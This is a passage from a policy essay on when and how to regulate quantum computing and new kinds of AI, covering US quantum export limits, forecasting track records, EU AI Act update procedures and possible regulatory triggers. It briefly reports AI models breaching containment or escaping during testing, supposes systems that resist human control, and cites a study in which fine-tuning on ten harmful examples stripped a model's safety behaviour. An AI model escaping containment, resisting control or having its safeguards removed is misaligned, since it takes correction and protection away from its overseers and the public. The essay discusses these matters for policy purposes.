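In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), issued by its Bureau of Industry and Security, introduced a licence requirement for exporting quantum computers above certain limits to any country. Exporters can use an exception for countries with equivalent controls. Otherwise the Bureau presumes it will approve sales to a group of close partners and refuse sales to countries such as China, and it considers the rest case by case.

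The limits combine size and quality. Size is the number of physical qubits that work, can interact with one another and are fully under the operator's control. Quality is the average error of the C-NOT gate, which flips one qubit if another is 1. Small errors matter because they accumulate. If each gate fails with probability e, a circuit with g gates runs without any error with probability

(1 − e)^g

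For 1,000 gates, that is about 0.004% when e is 1%, 37% when e is 0.1%, and 90% when e is 0.01%.

| Working physical qubits | The control applies if the C-NOT error is at most |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that a small machine with excellent qubits may be easier to scale up than a large one with poor qubits. Larger machines can also tolerate more errors, since they have more qubits for correcting them. Measuring both qubit count and error rate is better than counting qubits alone, and better than most compute thresholds, which have no equivalent of the error rate.

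The limits fit the designs that companies were building in 2024. The rule covers superconducting circuits, trapped ions, semiconductors and machines that compute with light, which create their qubits as they run. But it excludes annealers, which solve optimisation problems by settling into a low-energy state. D-Wave sells annealers with thousands of qubits, so the delivery company's route optimiser might well run on hardware that the rule does not control.

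A change in the basic unit would cause more trouble. The rule defines a physical qubit as a two-level quantum system, but some laboratories experiment with three-level systems, or qutrits. A machine with 33 qutrits has 3^33 amplitudes, about as many as one with 52 qubits. Under a literal reading, the rule might not count qutrits at all. The Bureau could count each qutrit as a qubit, since it can also serve as one, but the machine would then have 33 qubits, one short of the lowest limit. That limit is sensible for ordinary qubits, because a good server can simulate 33 of them using about 137 gigabytes of memory.

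The rule's limits are low enough to leave a margin for progress in error correction. The rule counts physical qubits and ignores logical ones, so a more efficient design could do the same work with a lower count. But if the count fell from 15,000 to 1,500, the rule would still apply at any error rate up to 0.6%. The low limits also mean that the rule will cover more and more ordinary machines as the technology matures.

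The control also applies to the machine, its parts and the knowledge needed to build it, so a foreign company that can't import a quantum computer may still be able to rent time on one. The Commerce Department has begun to deal with this problem for AI chips. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted chip exports to overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Its summary does not mention quantum computers.

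The quantum limits seem to have changed little. Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's selective review of the period to June 2026, reports much activity on AI chips, drones and Syria but nothing on quantum items.

One part of the 2024 rule shows how an agency can act early without doing much damage. Under US law, sharing controlled technical knowledge with a foreign employee can count as an export. The Bureau concluded that requiring licences for quantum researchers from countries such as China would be "devastating" to the field, because more than half of US degrees in quantum subjects go to temporary residents. So it gave employers general permission, which lets the research continue, and required annual reports, which show the Bureau who has access to the technology. It kept the power to require a licence for a particular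 person. The eCFR's *Reporting on quantum deemed exports and deemed reexports*, part of the online federal code, still included the reporting duty in June 2026.

### How well people have forecast AI

The cryptographers did not need an accurate date, but many proposals for regulating AI depend on one because lawmakers want to know whether a danger is two years away or thirty.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how AI would perform on four benchmarks a year later. Forecasters expected the best model to solve about 13% of MATH, a set of competition problems, but it solved 50%. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, they expected 57% and the result was 68%. However, image classifiers' resistance to deliberate tampering improved slightly more slowly than forecast. A regulator who relied on these forecasts would have expected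 less capable and more robust systems than the ones that appeared.

Forecasters in a 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), which held the tournament, published results for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. Subject experts had given probabilities of only 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, respectively, to scores as high as those that models had reached by June 2025. Superforecasters had underestimated progress even more.

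These three results are weaker evidence of bias than they look. A well-calibrated forecaster should see results above the median half the time, so three out of three would happen by chance one time in eight if the results were independent. They are not, because the same few models tend to do well on all three. A result with a 43.5% chance is also not surprising. But other studies also suggest bias. In July 2025 the institute reported on a survey of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Most of the experts had expected AI to reach one critical level of ability only after 2030, but it had done so in early 2025.

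The superforecasters did worse than the experts, perhaps because they had proved their skill on geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which introduces a newer survey by the institute, explains that most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. They stayed accurate over several years. Forecasters who expect things to go on much as before are often right about elections and wars, but that habit leads to errors when a technology is improving quickly.

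The panel's forecasts from spring 2026 have the same weakness. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about METR's measure of the length of software tasks that models can complete, using a success rate of 80% instead of about 50%. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours.

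The experts' longer forecast is harder to defend. The median expert thought it would take until 2030 for a model to reach eight hours. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months means a doubling every seven months. Growth from 3.4 to 8 hours takes

log(8 / 3.4) / log 2 ≈ 1.23 doublings,

and spreading those over the three years from the end of 2026 to the start of 2030 gives a doubling time of about 29 months. Taken together, the two medians imply that progress would suddenly become four times slower. Perhaps the experts had reasons to expect this, and the two medians need not come from the same people. But it looks more like people answering each question separately and becoming cautious as the dates get further away. The median superforecaster did better here, with 2028.

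Forecasts of AI's grander achievements have often erred in the opposite direction, by expecting them too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. More recent forecasters have often changed direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters, who generally moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. Only one did so in 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which uses a detailed model of AI progress, also moved its dates slightly earlier. Any one of these changes may have been a reasonable response to new evidence, but a law that takes three years to pass can't keep up with changes this frequent.

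### When general AI might arrive

Current forecasts of AGI vary widely. In November 2026 Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gave a chance of over 50% that "Minimal AGI", with roughly the cognitive abilities of a typical person, would arrive before 2028. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports his provisional estimate as 65%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

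The institute's milestone is much harder to reach. A commercially available system would have to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as they do. A system that could do the mental work of a typical adult but wrote worse contracts than a very good lawyer would satisfy Legg's definition but not the institute's. Both forecasts could be right, with Minimal AGI arriving in 2027 and the institute's version twenty years later.

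The Forecasting Research Institute also asked an unusual question: when would most of the panel agree that AGI existed? People may take years to agree about something that has already happened. An earlier survey question also asked for predictions about the panel's future opinions, and the institute revised its report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*, after critics objected to how it had presented those predictions.

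The medians of 2050 and 2047 also assume that the panel will reach agreement before 2100, to which the median respondent gave an 80% chance. The experts' unconditional chance by 2050 is therefore nearer to

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%,

and by 2039, the date by which they put the conditional chance at 25%, it is about 20%. Multiplying medians like this is only approximate, but it shows that the experts' view is further from Legg's than the headline dates suggest.

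Wording alone can produce a gap of this size. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should have been close, yet they were 69 years apart. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a 2022 survey.

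Different definitions could therefore explain most of the gap between Legg's forecast and the panel's, but probably not all of it. The question about eight-hour software tasks did not depend on the definition of AGI, yet the experts' answers still implied a sharp slowdown that someone with Legg's forecast probably would not expect. The institute could find out how much of the gap comes from definitions by also asking its panel for a forecast using Legg's definition.

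It is hard for a legislature to write a duty that starts "when AGI arrives" because that might be next year or in the 2050s, depending on the definition of AGI.

### Acting early or waiting

In the long-running debate over when to regulate, *Towards an Atomic Agency for Quantum-AI* (Kop, 2025) argues for caution. Kop, who founded the Stanford Center for Responsible Quantum Technology, thinks American rules on quantum technology will spread worldwide because foreign companies will adopt them to keep access to the US market and American partners. If the United States writes those rules with little idea of how the technology will develop, they may stifle innovation or commit everyone to an inferior design. Export controls could also encourage rivals to become self-sufficient.

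Kop is right that nobody knows which kind of quantum computer will win. But the cryptographers in 2016 knew even less, and it did them no harm because they understood the danger well. Uncertainty about a machine's design is a much stronger reason to avoid rules that describe the machine than to avoid rules about a harm whose cause is already clear.

Kop also claims that early rules tend to be wrong. The export limits, with their odd treatment of annealers and qutrits, give this some support, and so does the cryptography competition. SIKE was attractive because its keys were unusually small. If NIST had needed to choose a standard in 2018, it might have picked SIKE, which a single processor core could later break in an hour. NIST started early but then took eight years, which is quite different from legislating early.

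The harm a regulatory mistake does depends on how easily someone can correct it. The Delaney Clause stayed in force for 38 years before Congress amended it, while NIST lost only one candidate out of many when SIKE failed. Kop accepts this point and recommends regulatory sandboxes, rules that expire unless lawmakers renew them, and "regulatory humility". But the same paper proposes a United Nations treaty on quantum technology and suggests that an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could enforce it, which is hard to reconcile with those recommendations. If uncertainty is a reason to be careful about export limits that one American agency can rewrite, it is a stronger reason to be careful about a treaty that dozens of governments would have to renegotiate.

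People who prefer to wait also assume that they will learn something in time, which is sometimes true. A regulator who waits two years to see whether anyone can match a new quantum algorithm on an ordinary computer will probably get an answer. Waiting has helped less with general AI, where years of new evidence have moved the forecast dates back and forth without bringing forecasters closer to agreement. AGI might arrive while a government is still waiting for them to agree.

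Meanwhile, as Collingridge argued, markets and harms can become established. The European experts surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues seem to share this worry: 55% of the first-round panel were especially concerned about the concentration of power, more than about disinformation or discrimination. By the time the EU added general-purpose models to the AI Act, late in the process, the companies it was regulating already had a very popular product to defend. Some harms can't be reversed by a later rule, such as the loss of privacy when an attacker copies and decrypts medical records.

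That reply is strongest for permanent harms, and many harms are not permanent. If a bank's quantum model treats some applicants unfairly in 2029, a court can award them compensation and the bank can change the model. The unfair treatment would be bad for those applicants, but it would not justify banning quantum credit scoring now.

A regulator could still act on credit scoring today by requiring banks to record how many runs each quantum decision is based on. It is already clear how too few runs would cause unfairness, the record would cost little, and the rule would make sense whether the first bank uses quantum scoring in 2028 or 2045. A ban on lending models that use more than 100 qubits would be a poor early rule, because qubit count has no clear connection to fairness and the ban would soon run into the same problems as the export limits.

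General AI is a more mixed case. People understand the danger of a very capable model being stolen, and companies know many of the measures that would make theft harder, so lawmakers have little reason to delay security duties. Nobody has a tested remedy for a system that resists human control, so a detailed law on it would mostly require companies to follow present guesses. Funding research and requiring companies to report incidents would still be worthwhile, whether Legg's dates or the panel's prove correct.

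## Rules that can be updated without a new law

Lawmakers who act early will get some things wrong, so it matters how quickly their mistakes can be corrected. Many laws let an agency change certain parts without going back to the legislature. The experts whom Ojanen and colleagues surveyed ranked such updates second among ways of keeping the AI Act future-proof, after resources for enforcement. But an agency can change only the parts the legislature has delegated to it. In the AI Act these are mostly numbers and lists, and a new AI paradigm could cause problems in other parts of the Act.

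### What the Commission can change on its own

According to a European Commission FAQ (2025), the Commission can use delegated acts to change the Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III and its compute threshold for systemic risk. Under *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the threshold, or add benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary" to keep up with developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. This duty is weakened because the Commission itself decides when a change is necessary.

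The European Commission says it could adjust the figure or add more thresholds. It could probably add an indicator for quantum computers, such as the number of reliable gates in a training run. But it couldn't redefine a floating-point operation to include a quantum gate, because that definition is in Article 3, which the Commission has no power to amend.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI* sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts from every member state, and it normally also publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. Once it adopts the act, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can add another three. If neither objects, the act takes effect. An objection in the Parliament needs a majority of all its members, 361 out of 720, so absent members in effect count in the Commission's favour.

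Either institution can also take the power away at any time. Otherwise it lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews itself.

The Commission's power over the high-risk list is narrower. A new use must fall within one of the eight areas already in Annex III, such as employment or education, and must be at least as risky as the uses already listed. Only the legislature can add a ninth area.

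Only the legislature can change the definition of an AI system. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have let the Commission update the annex of AI techniques by delegated act, but lawmakers dropped that power when they replaced the annex with a functional definition. The functional definition should need updating less often but is much harder to update. The Commission can revise its guidelines on the definition at any time, but courts don't have to follow them.

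### Designating a single model

Designation is probably the most useful power for dealing with a surprising new model. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission can put an individual general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class, whatever its training compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel.

Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the evidence the Commission must consider. This includes the size of the model and its dataset, and the compute used in training, for which the Commission may substitute cost, time or energy use. It also includes the model's performance in tests, its autonomy, its tools and its ability to learn new tasks. The Commission also considers how many people use the model, and presumes a large impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it.

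Several of these criteria would work for a machine that has no parameters in the usual sense. Officials could test how quickly a device made of living neurons learns a new task without knowing how its cells learn. Recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for an overall assessment, so a model need not score highly on every criterion. The Commission can also update the criteria by delegated act.

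The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, or challenge the decision in court. Each designation covers only one general-purpose model, which is the larger limitation.

Under *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (Springlex, 2025), the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act on an alert once 31 of the scientific panel's 60 members have voted for it. The two weeks begin only when the alert is complete, and the Office can restart the wait by asking for more information.

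The panel also helps the AI Office in less formal ways. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that since October 2026 the panel has supplied questions for the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, and what they had changed since. The Commission does not mention a formal alert.

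### Codes and scheduled reviews

In a code of practice, companies and independent experts work out how to meet duties that the Act states only in general terms. The code for general-purpose models took about nine months, from a first meeting in September 2024 to publication in July 2025. A new chapter on models that keep learning might take less time. But signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show the AI Office how it does so by other means.

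Until July 2026, the Commission could approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. Lawmakers removed that power, reasoning that codes have limited legal effect. The Commission can still write common rules for general-purpose models if it finds the code inadequate.

According to the schedule on its *Article 112* page, the European Commission checks the AI Act's list of banned practices and its high-risk list, Annex III, once a year. By August 2028 it must report on whether Annex III needs new areas and whether the AI Office has enough powers and staff. The first general review of the Act is due by August 2029. Until then, no one is required to check whether the definition of AI still works, although the Commission may propose an amendment whenever it thinks technological change requires one.

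### From a warning to a duty

Suppose a researcher on the panel finds in January 2027 that a general-purpose model has become dangerously good at breaking into computer systems. The model keeps learning after release. Its developer trained it with only 10^24 operations, so the Act doesn't presume that it poses systemic risk.

The panel might need one or two months to collect evidence and vote. The AI Office would have two weeks to respond. It would then ask for documents and test the model, which could take two to four months. The Commission would need another month or two to hear the developer and reach a decision. In total, the process would take between four and a half and eight and a half months. The law sets only the two-week deadline, and the other figures are estimates.

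They may be optimistic. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. The office began by sending questions to more than 30 companies that month, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Several urgent cases at once would stretch a unit of that size.

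Once the Commission designated the model, its developer would have to test it and reduce its risks. The Commission would need a delegated act to cover all similar models.

| Route | Who decides | Realistic time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | The Commission | 4½ to 8½ months | One general-purpose model at a time |
| Delegated act on the threshold | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | 9 to 18 months | Cannot change definitions or bans |
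| Code of practice | Companies and experts, with the AI Office | About 9 months | Voluntary |
| Amendment | The Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | 8 months at best | Needs a political majority |

A delegated act is estimated to take six to twelve months to prepare and three to six months to scrutinise. Preparation can take longer, since the Commission made the existing threshold a priority for 2026 and has not yet changed it.

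Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubt about whether the AI Act covers models that escape while a company is testing them. The likely reason is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026). If a court read the exclusion broadly, bringing such an escape under the Act would require an amendment, because neither an alert nor a delegated act could do so.

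### How fast the legislature moved in 2026

The first amendment to the EU's AI Act took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, compared with more than three years for the original Act. The Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its amendments on 26 March and the agreed text on 16 June, and the Council adopted that text on 29 June. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), entered into force on 27 July.

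Lawmakers could act quickly partly because everyone faced the same deadline. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August, and the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Six days before that date, lawmakers postponed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months. A warning about a new paradigm would have no such deadline, and the people affected would probably disagree about whether there was a problem at all.

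The regulation makes 43 numbered changes to the AI Act. Lawmakers banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. This required a new law because the Commission cannot add a ban by delegated act. Lawmakers also gave the AI Office more power over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

They barely changed the definitions. They narrowed "safety component", a term used to decide whether AI inside a product is high-risk, and added two categories of small and medium-sized company. They did not change the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model, the compute threshold, or the rules on designation, alerts and reviews.

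Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only gave itself more time. Raposo's complaint is that the Act demands too much of companies, and the new bans are hardly cosmetic. But "more cosmetic than real" is about right as a description of how the amendment prepares the Act for unfamiliar technology.

The new Annex XIV is a small exception. Independent bodies must check certain high-risk systems before sale, and the annex lists the kinds of AI for which each body can be approved. One code covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes", and the Commission can add more codes by delegated act. The codes determine only who is qualified to inspect a system, so adding one doesn't bring any new system under the Act.

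The same annex has a code for AI systems "based on search and optimisation". This is relevant to the delivery company's quantum route optimiser, because the legislature has now assumed in binding text that some search methods count as AI, without specifying which ones.

### Reviews, expiry dates and sandboxes

California gave its Department of Technology less power than the EU gave the Commission. Under SB 53, the department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers, but only the legislature can change them. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency set a new compute threshold by regulation, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

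The yearly report at least makes the department review the definitions, and it comes more often than the EU's general review. But the law also directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training whether it will be covered. These are good criteria, and training compute meets more of them than any capability test does. The department may therefore keep recommending a compute threshold after compute has stopped being a good guide to risk.

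A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Utah attached one to its AI Policy Act of 2024, which requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI. The act was due to expire in May 2025, but legislators amended it and extended it to July 2027.

Expiry dates have a longer record in surveillance law. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the US government demand business records, was originally due to expire in 2005. Congress extended it several times with fairly modest changes. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using it to collect phone records in bulk, the approaching deadline helped reformers end that practice. The power lapsed in 2020. An expiry date can therefore force a real debate, but it seems to do so only when there is also new information to consider.

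If a duty to test dangerous AI products lapses because legislators can't agree to renew it, the public loses protection. The lapse of a state power is less of a concern, because citizens lose little protection against the state. A legislature could keep the testing duty in force and let only the technical details expire. For example, a compute threshold could lapse after three years while the duty continued for any model the regulator named.

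Regulatory sandboxes are better at producing evidence than at changing rules. Under the AI Act, a company and an authority agree on a plan for testing a system for a limited time before release. The company remains liable for any damage, but the authority will not fine it if it follows the plan in good faith. National authorities must report what they learned, including any suggestions for revising the Act. The 2026 amendment gave member states until August 2027 to open their sandboxes, a year longer than before, and allowed the AI Office to open its own.

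Utah's experience shows how a sandbox can lead to a rule. The state's Office of AI Policy made its first agreement with ElizaChat, a company developing a mental-health app for teenagers. The office also studied mental-health chatbots more generally, and in 2025 the state passed a law on them. The process was quick, but companies have to volunteer for a sandbox, and the developers who most need watching may have the least reason to join.

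### Starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues propose starting with broad principles and adding detailed rules later, so that updating would be part of the regulation from the start. They also want governments to build expertise urgently, because the early stage depends on it.

One principle might be that a developer must protect a powerful model from theft. At first, each company would decide how to do this and explain its choice to the regulator. If several companies adopted the same protection and it stopped attacks, the regulator could require it of every company. If the next model ran on unfamiliar hardware, that detailed rule might no longer make sense, but the principle would still apply while the regulator wrote a new rule.

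This approach suits new AI paradigms. SB 53 already resembles the first stage, since large developers write and publish their own safety frameworks, but it lacks close supervision. If a company interprets a principle too loosely, no one will correct it unless an official knows enough to object. Detailed rules could also copy the practices of the largest companies, which a small firm with a different kind of AI might be unable to follow.

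### Systems that keep learning

All these mechanisms update the rules, but a system that keeps learning after release changes too. If a review takes 90 days and the system changes every month, the regulator's approval will be three versions out of date when it arrives. If each customer's copy learns separately, there may be thousands of untested versions.

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that further training on ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, could remove most of the safety behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened it, though less. A rule that required a new test only after a certain amount of extra training could therefore miss such changes. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models have this weakness, because a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes its provider only if the modification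 uses more than a third of the original training compute.

Medical regulators have dealt with a simpler version of the problem. In December 2022 Congress allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will collect new data, retrain the software, test the result and inform users. It also assesses the risks of each change and of all the changes together. After approval, it can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. Any other significant change needs a new review.

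A company might sell software that finds 90% of the lung tumours in scans. Its plan for updating the software allows retraining twice a year on images from new scanners. Before releasing a new version, the company must test it on 400 scans with known tumours that are never used for training. The new version's detection rate may be at most one percentage point lower than the last version's.

This sounds strict, but it has two faults. With 400 scans, the measured rate has a standard error of

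√(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points, so the test can't reliably detect a decline of one point. And five updates that each lost one point would all be within the rule, yet together they would bring the software down to 85%. Statisticians call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. The FDA could prevent much of it by requiring more scans and comparing every version with the original.

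The AI Act's exemption for changes documented at the first assessment works similarly and would suit the bank with a quantum credit scorer. The plan could let the bank adjust the trained angles every month but require a new assessment before it changed the circuit or reduced the number of runs. The bank would compare approval rates for different groups after each update and keep old versions so that it could investigate complaints.

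The method requires a system with a known purpose and a test of how well it serves that purpose, and the general AI office worker has neither. A plan for such a system could still limit how it changes. The developer might release each customer's changes only in weekly batches, repeat the tests for dangerous abilities on a sample of copies, and return any copy that failed to its previous version. This would catch less than the FDA's scheme does, and Qi's result suggests that a week may sometimes be too long, but it would still be much better than a single test before release.

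### The price of flexibility

An agency with wide enough powers would not need any of these procedures. The US government's actions in June 2026 are an example. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

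The Commerce Department did not need a definition of AGI or a compute threshold to act, and it could presumably have done the same to a model built in an entirely new way. The whole episode took 19 days, about as long as the EU's AI Office might spend on the first response to an alert. That speed would be very useful if a model really were about to cause a disaster.

The drawback is that other developers learned very little about what they had to do. A company planning its next model could not look up which ability had caused the problem or what would satisfy the government. In November 2026 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Congress had also exempted most decisions under the main export-control law from the usual rules on public consultation and judicial review. It did so with weapons and sensitive technology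 in mind, and never voted on using those powers to decide when the public could use a chatbot.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out. There is no evidence that the government treated Anthropic unfairly, but an outsider could not tell whether it did. Large companies can influence slower procedures too, because they can afford to attend every consultation and supply most of the technical evidence. But a consultation leaves a record that a rival or a journalist can examine.

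Delegating details doesn't always make a law more certain. The EU left much of the detail on high-risk systems to standards bodies. The standards were late, so companies faced duties they didn't know how to meet, and lawmakers had to postpone those duties. A power to update a rule is only useful if the body that holds it has the staff to use it on time.

For emergencies, a legislature could combine speed with some of these protections. It could let a regulator immediately suspend a model that posed any serious danger, whatever hardware it ran on, but make the order lapse after 30 days unless the regulator published its reasons, minus any sensitive details, and a court agreed to extend it. Under such a law, the Commerce Department could still have acted on 12 June, and Anthropic's competitors would have had some idea of what to avoid.

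## What could trigger duties across different kinds of AI

A regulator that can suspend any dangerous model must still find it first. For routine duties, such as testing before release, the law must also specify in advance who has to comply. A trigger is the fact that brings a company or system under a duty. Training compute is the usual trigger for the most advanced models, but it works poorly for quantum computers and small, efficient models.

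Three invented cases help in comparing the alternatives.

A company rents out a quantum chemistry service. Customers enter a molecule, and a quantum model trained on past experiments predicts how the molecule will behave in the body. Drug companies use the service to avoid poisonous compounds, but someone could also use it to search for poisons.

A firm with 30 employees trains a general learner, which picks up new tasks quickly and keeps learning after release. Training takes 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and the computing costs about $70,000 at the chip price that Heim and Koessler assumed.

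Another company runs 10,000 agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves and here divide up the work and check one another's results. It builds them from several models, each trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, so every model is below the EU threshold. Counting the compute used to run models, which Caputo considered as a remedy, would not help much. If each agent uses 50 billion parameters and produces 50 tokens a second, the group performs

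2 × (5 × 10^10) × 50 × 10^4 = 5 × 10^16 operations a second.

At that rate, matching the compute used to train one of the models would take about two and a half years. Even if reading documents multiplied the work by ten, it would take three months.

### Measured capability

Duties could instead be triggered by tests of what a system can do. Danger depends much more directly on ability than on compute, and a test of whether a system helps people make a poison works the same way whether the system runs on an ordinary chip, a quantum computer or neurons grown in a dish.

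Leading AI companies already specify in advance which abilities would create intolerable risks without safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. One example is helping people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. To test for this, testers can ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without it, and compare how many succeed.

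Suppose each group has 50 novices, and 5 succeed without the model and 15 with it. The model appears to add 20 percentage points, but the standard error of that difference is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 50 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.077,

so the 95% interval runs from about 5 points to 35. If the law set the trigger at 15 points, this trial could not show which side of the line the model was on. A larger trial could, at a higher price.

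For general ability, a regulator could use an index that combines many tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains one that grew out of the work of Ho and colleagues and relies on item response theory, a statistical method common in school examinations. In its usual form, a model of ability C gets this share of a benchmark right:

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model scores 50% when its ability equals D. Fitting the formula to many models and benchmarks puts them all on one scale, even if each model was tested on only some of the benchmarks.

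A regulator could therefore keep the same legal standard while replacing tests, which quickly become outdated. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores much above 93% are impossible without cheating. A law that applied only to models scoring over 95% would have looked strict in 2020, but no model could have reached that threshold without cheating.

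An index built from language and code tests would still be useless for the chemistry service, which could not attempt most of them. The most capable models are also becoming harder to test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem for the abilities that matter most in AI research.

Somebody also has to test for dangerous abilities, and the 30-person firm may never think to do so. A capability trigger therefore needs another trigger that determines who must test.

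### A limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss, which developers already calculate during training. It measures how badly a base model predicts text, and its exponential, e^loss, is called perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is normal, those losses correspond to perplexities of 2.69, 2.48 and 2.14. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities somewhere between 0.70 and 0.68. At the pace that Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

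Under the proposal, developers would agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. This would be a voluntary commitment, but a legislature could use the same limits to trigger legal duties. A loss limit has a clear advantage over a compute limit because it still applies if a better algorithm lets a company reach the same loss with a tenth of the operations.

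Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives Kaplan's examples, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

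| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the same figures. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The difference in loss is also small, as GPT-4.5 gave the right token only about 2.6% more probability than o3 did (as a geometric average). Kaplan concludes that loss indicates the least a model can do but not the most.

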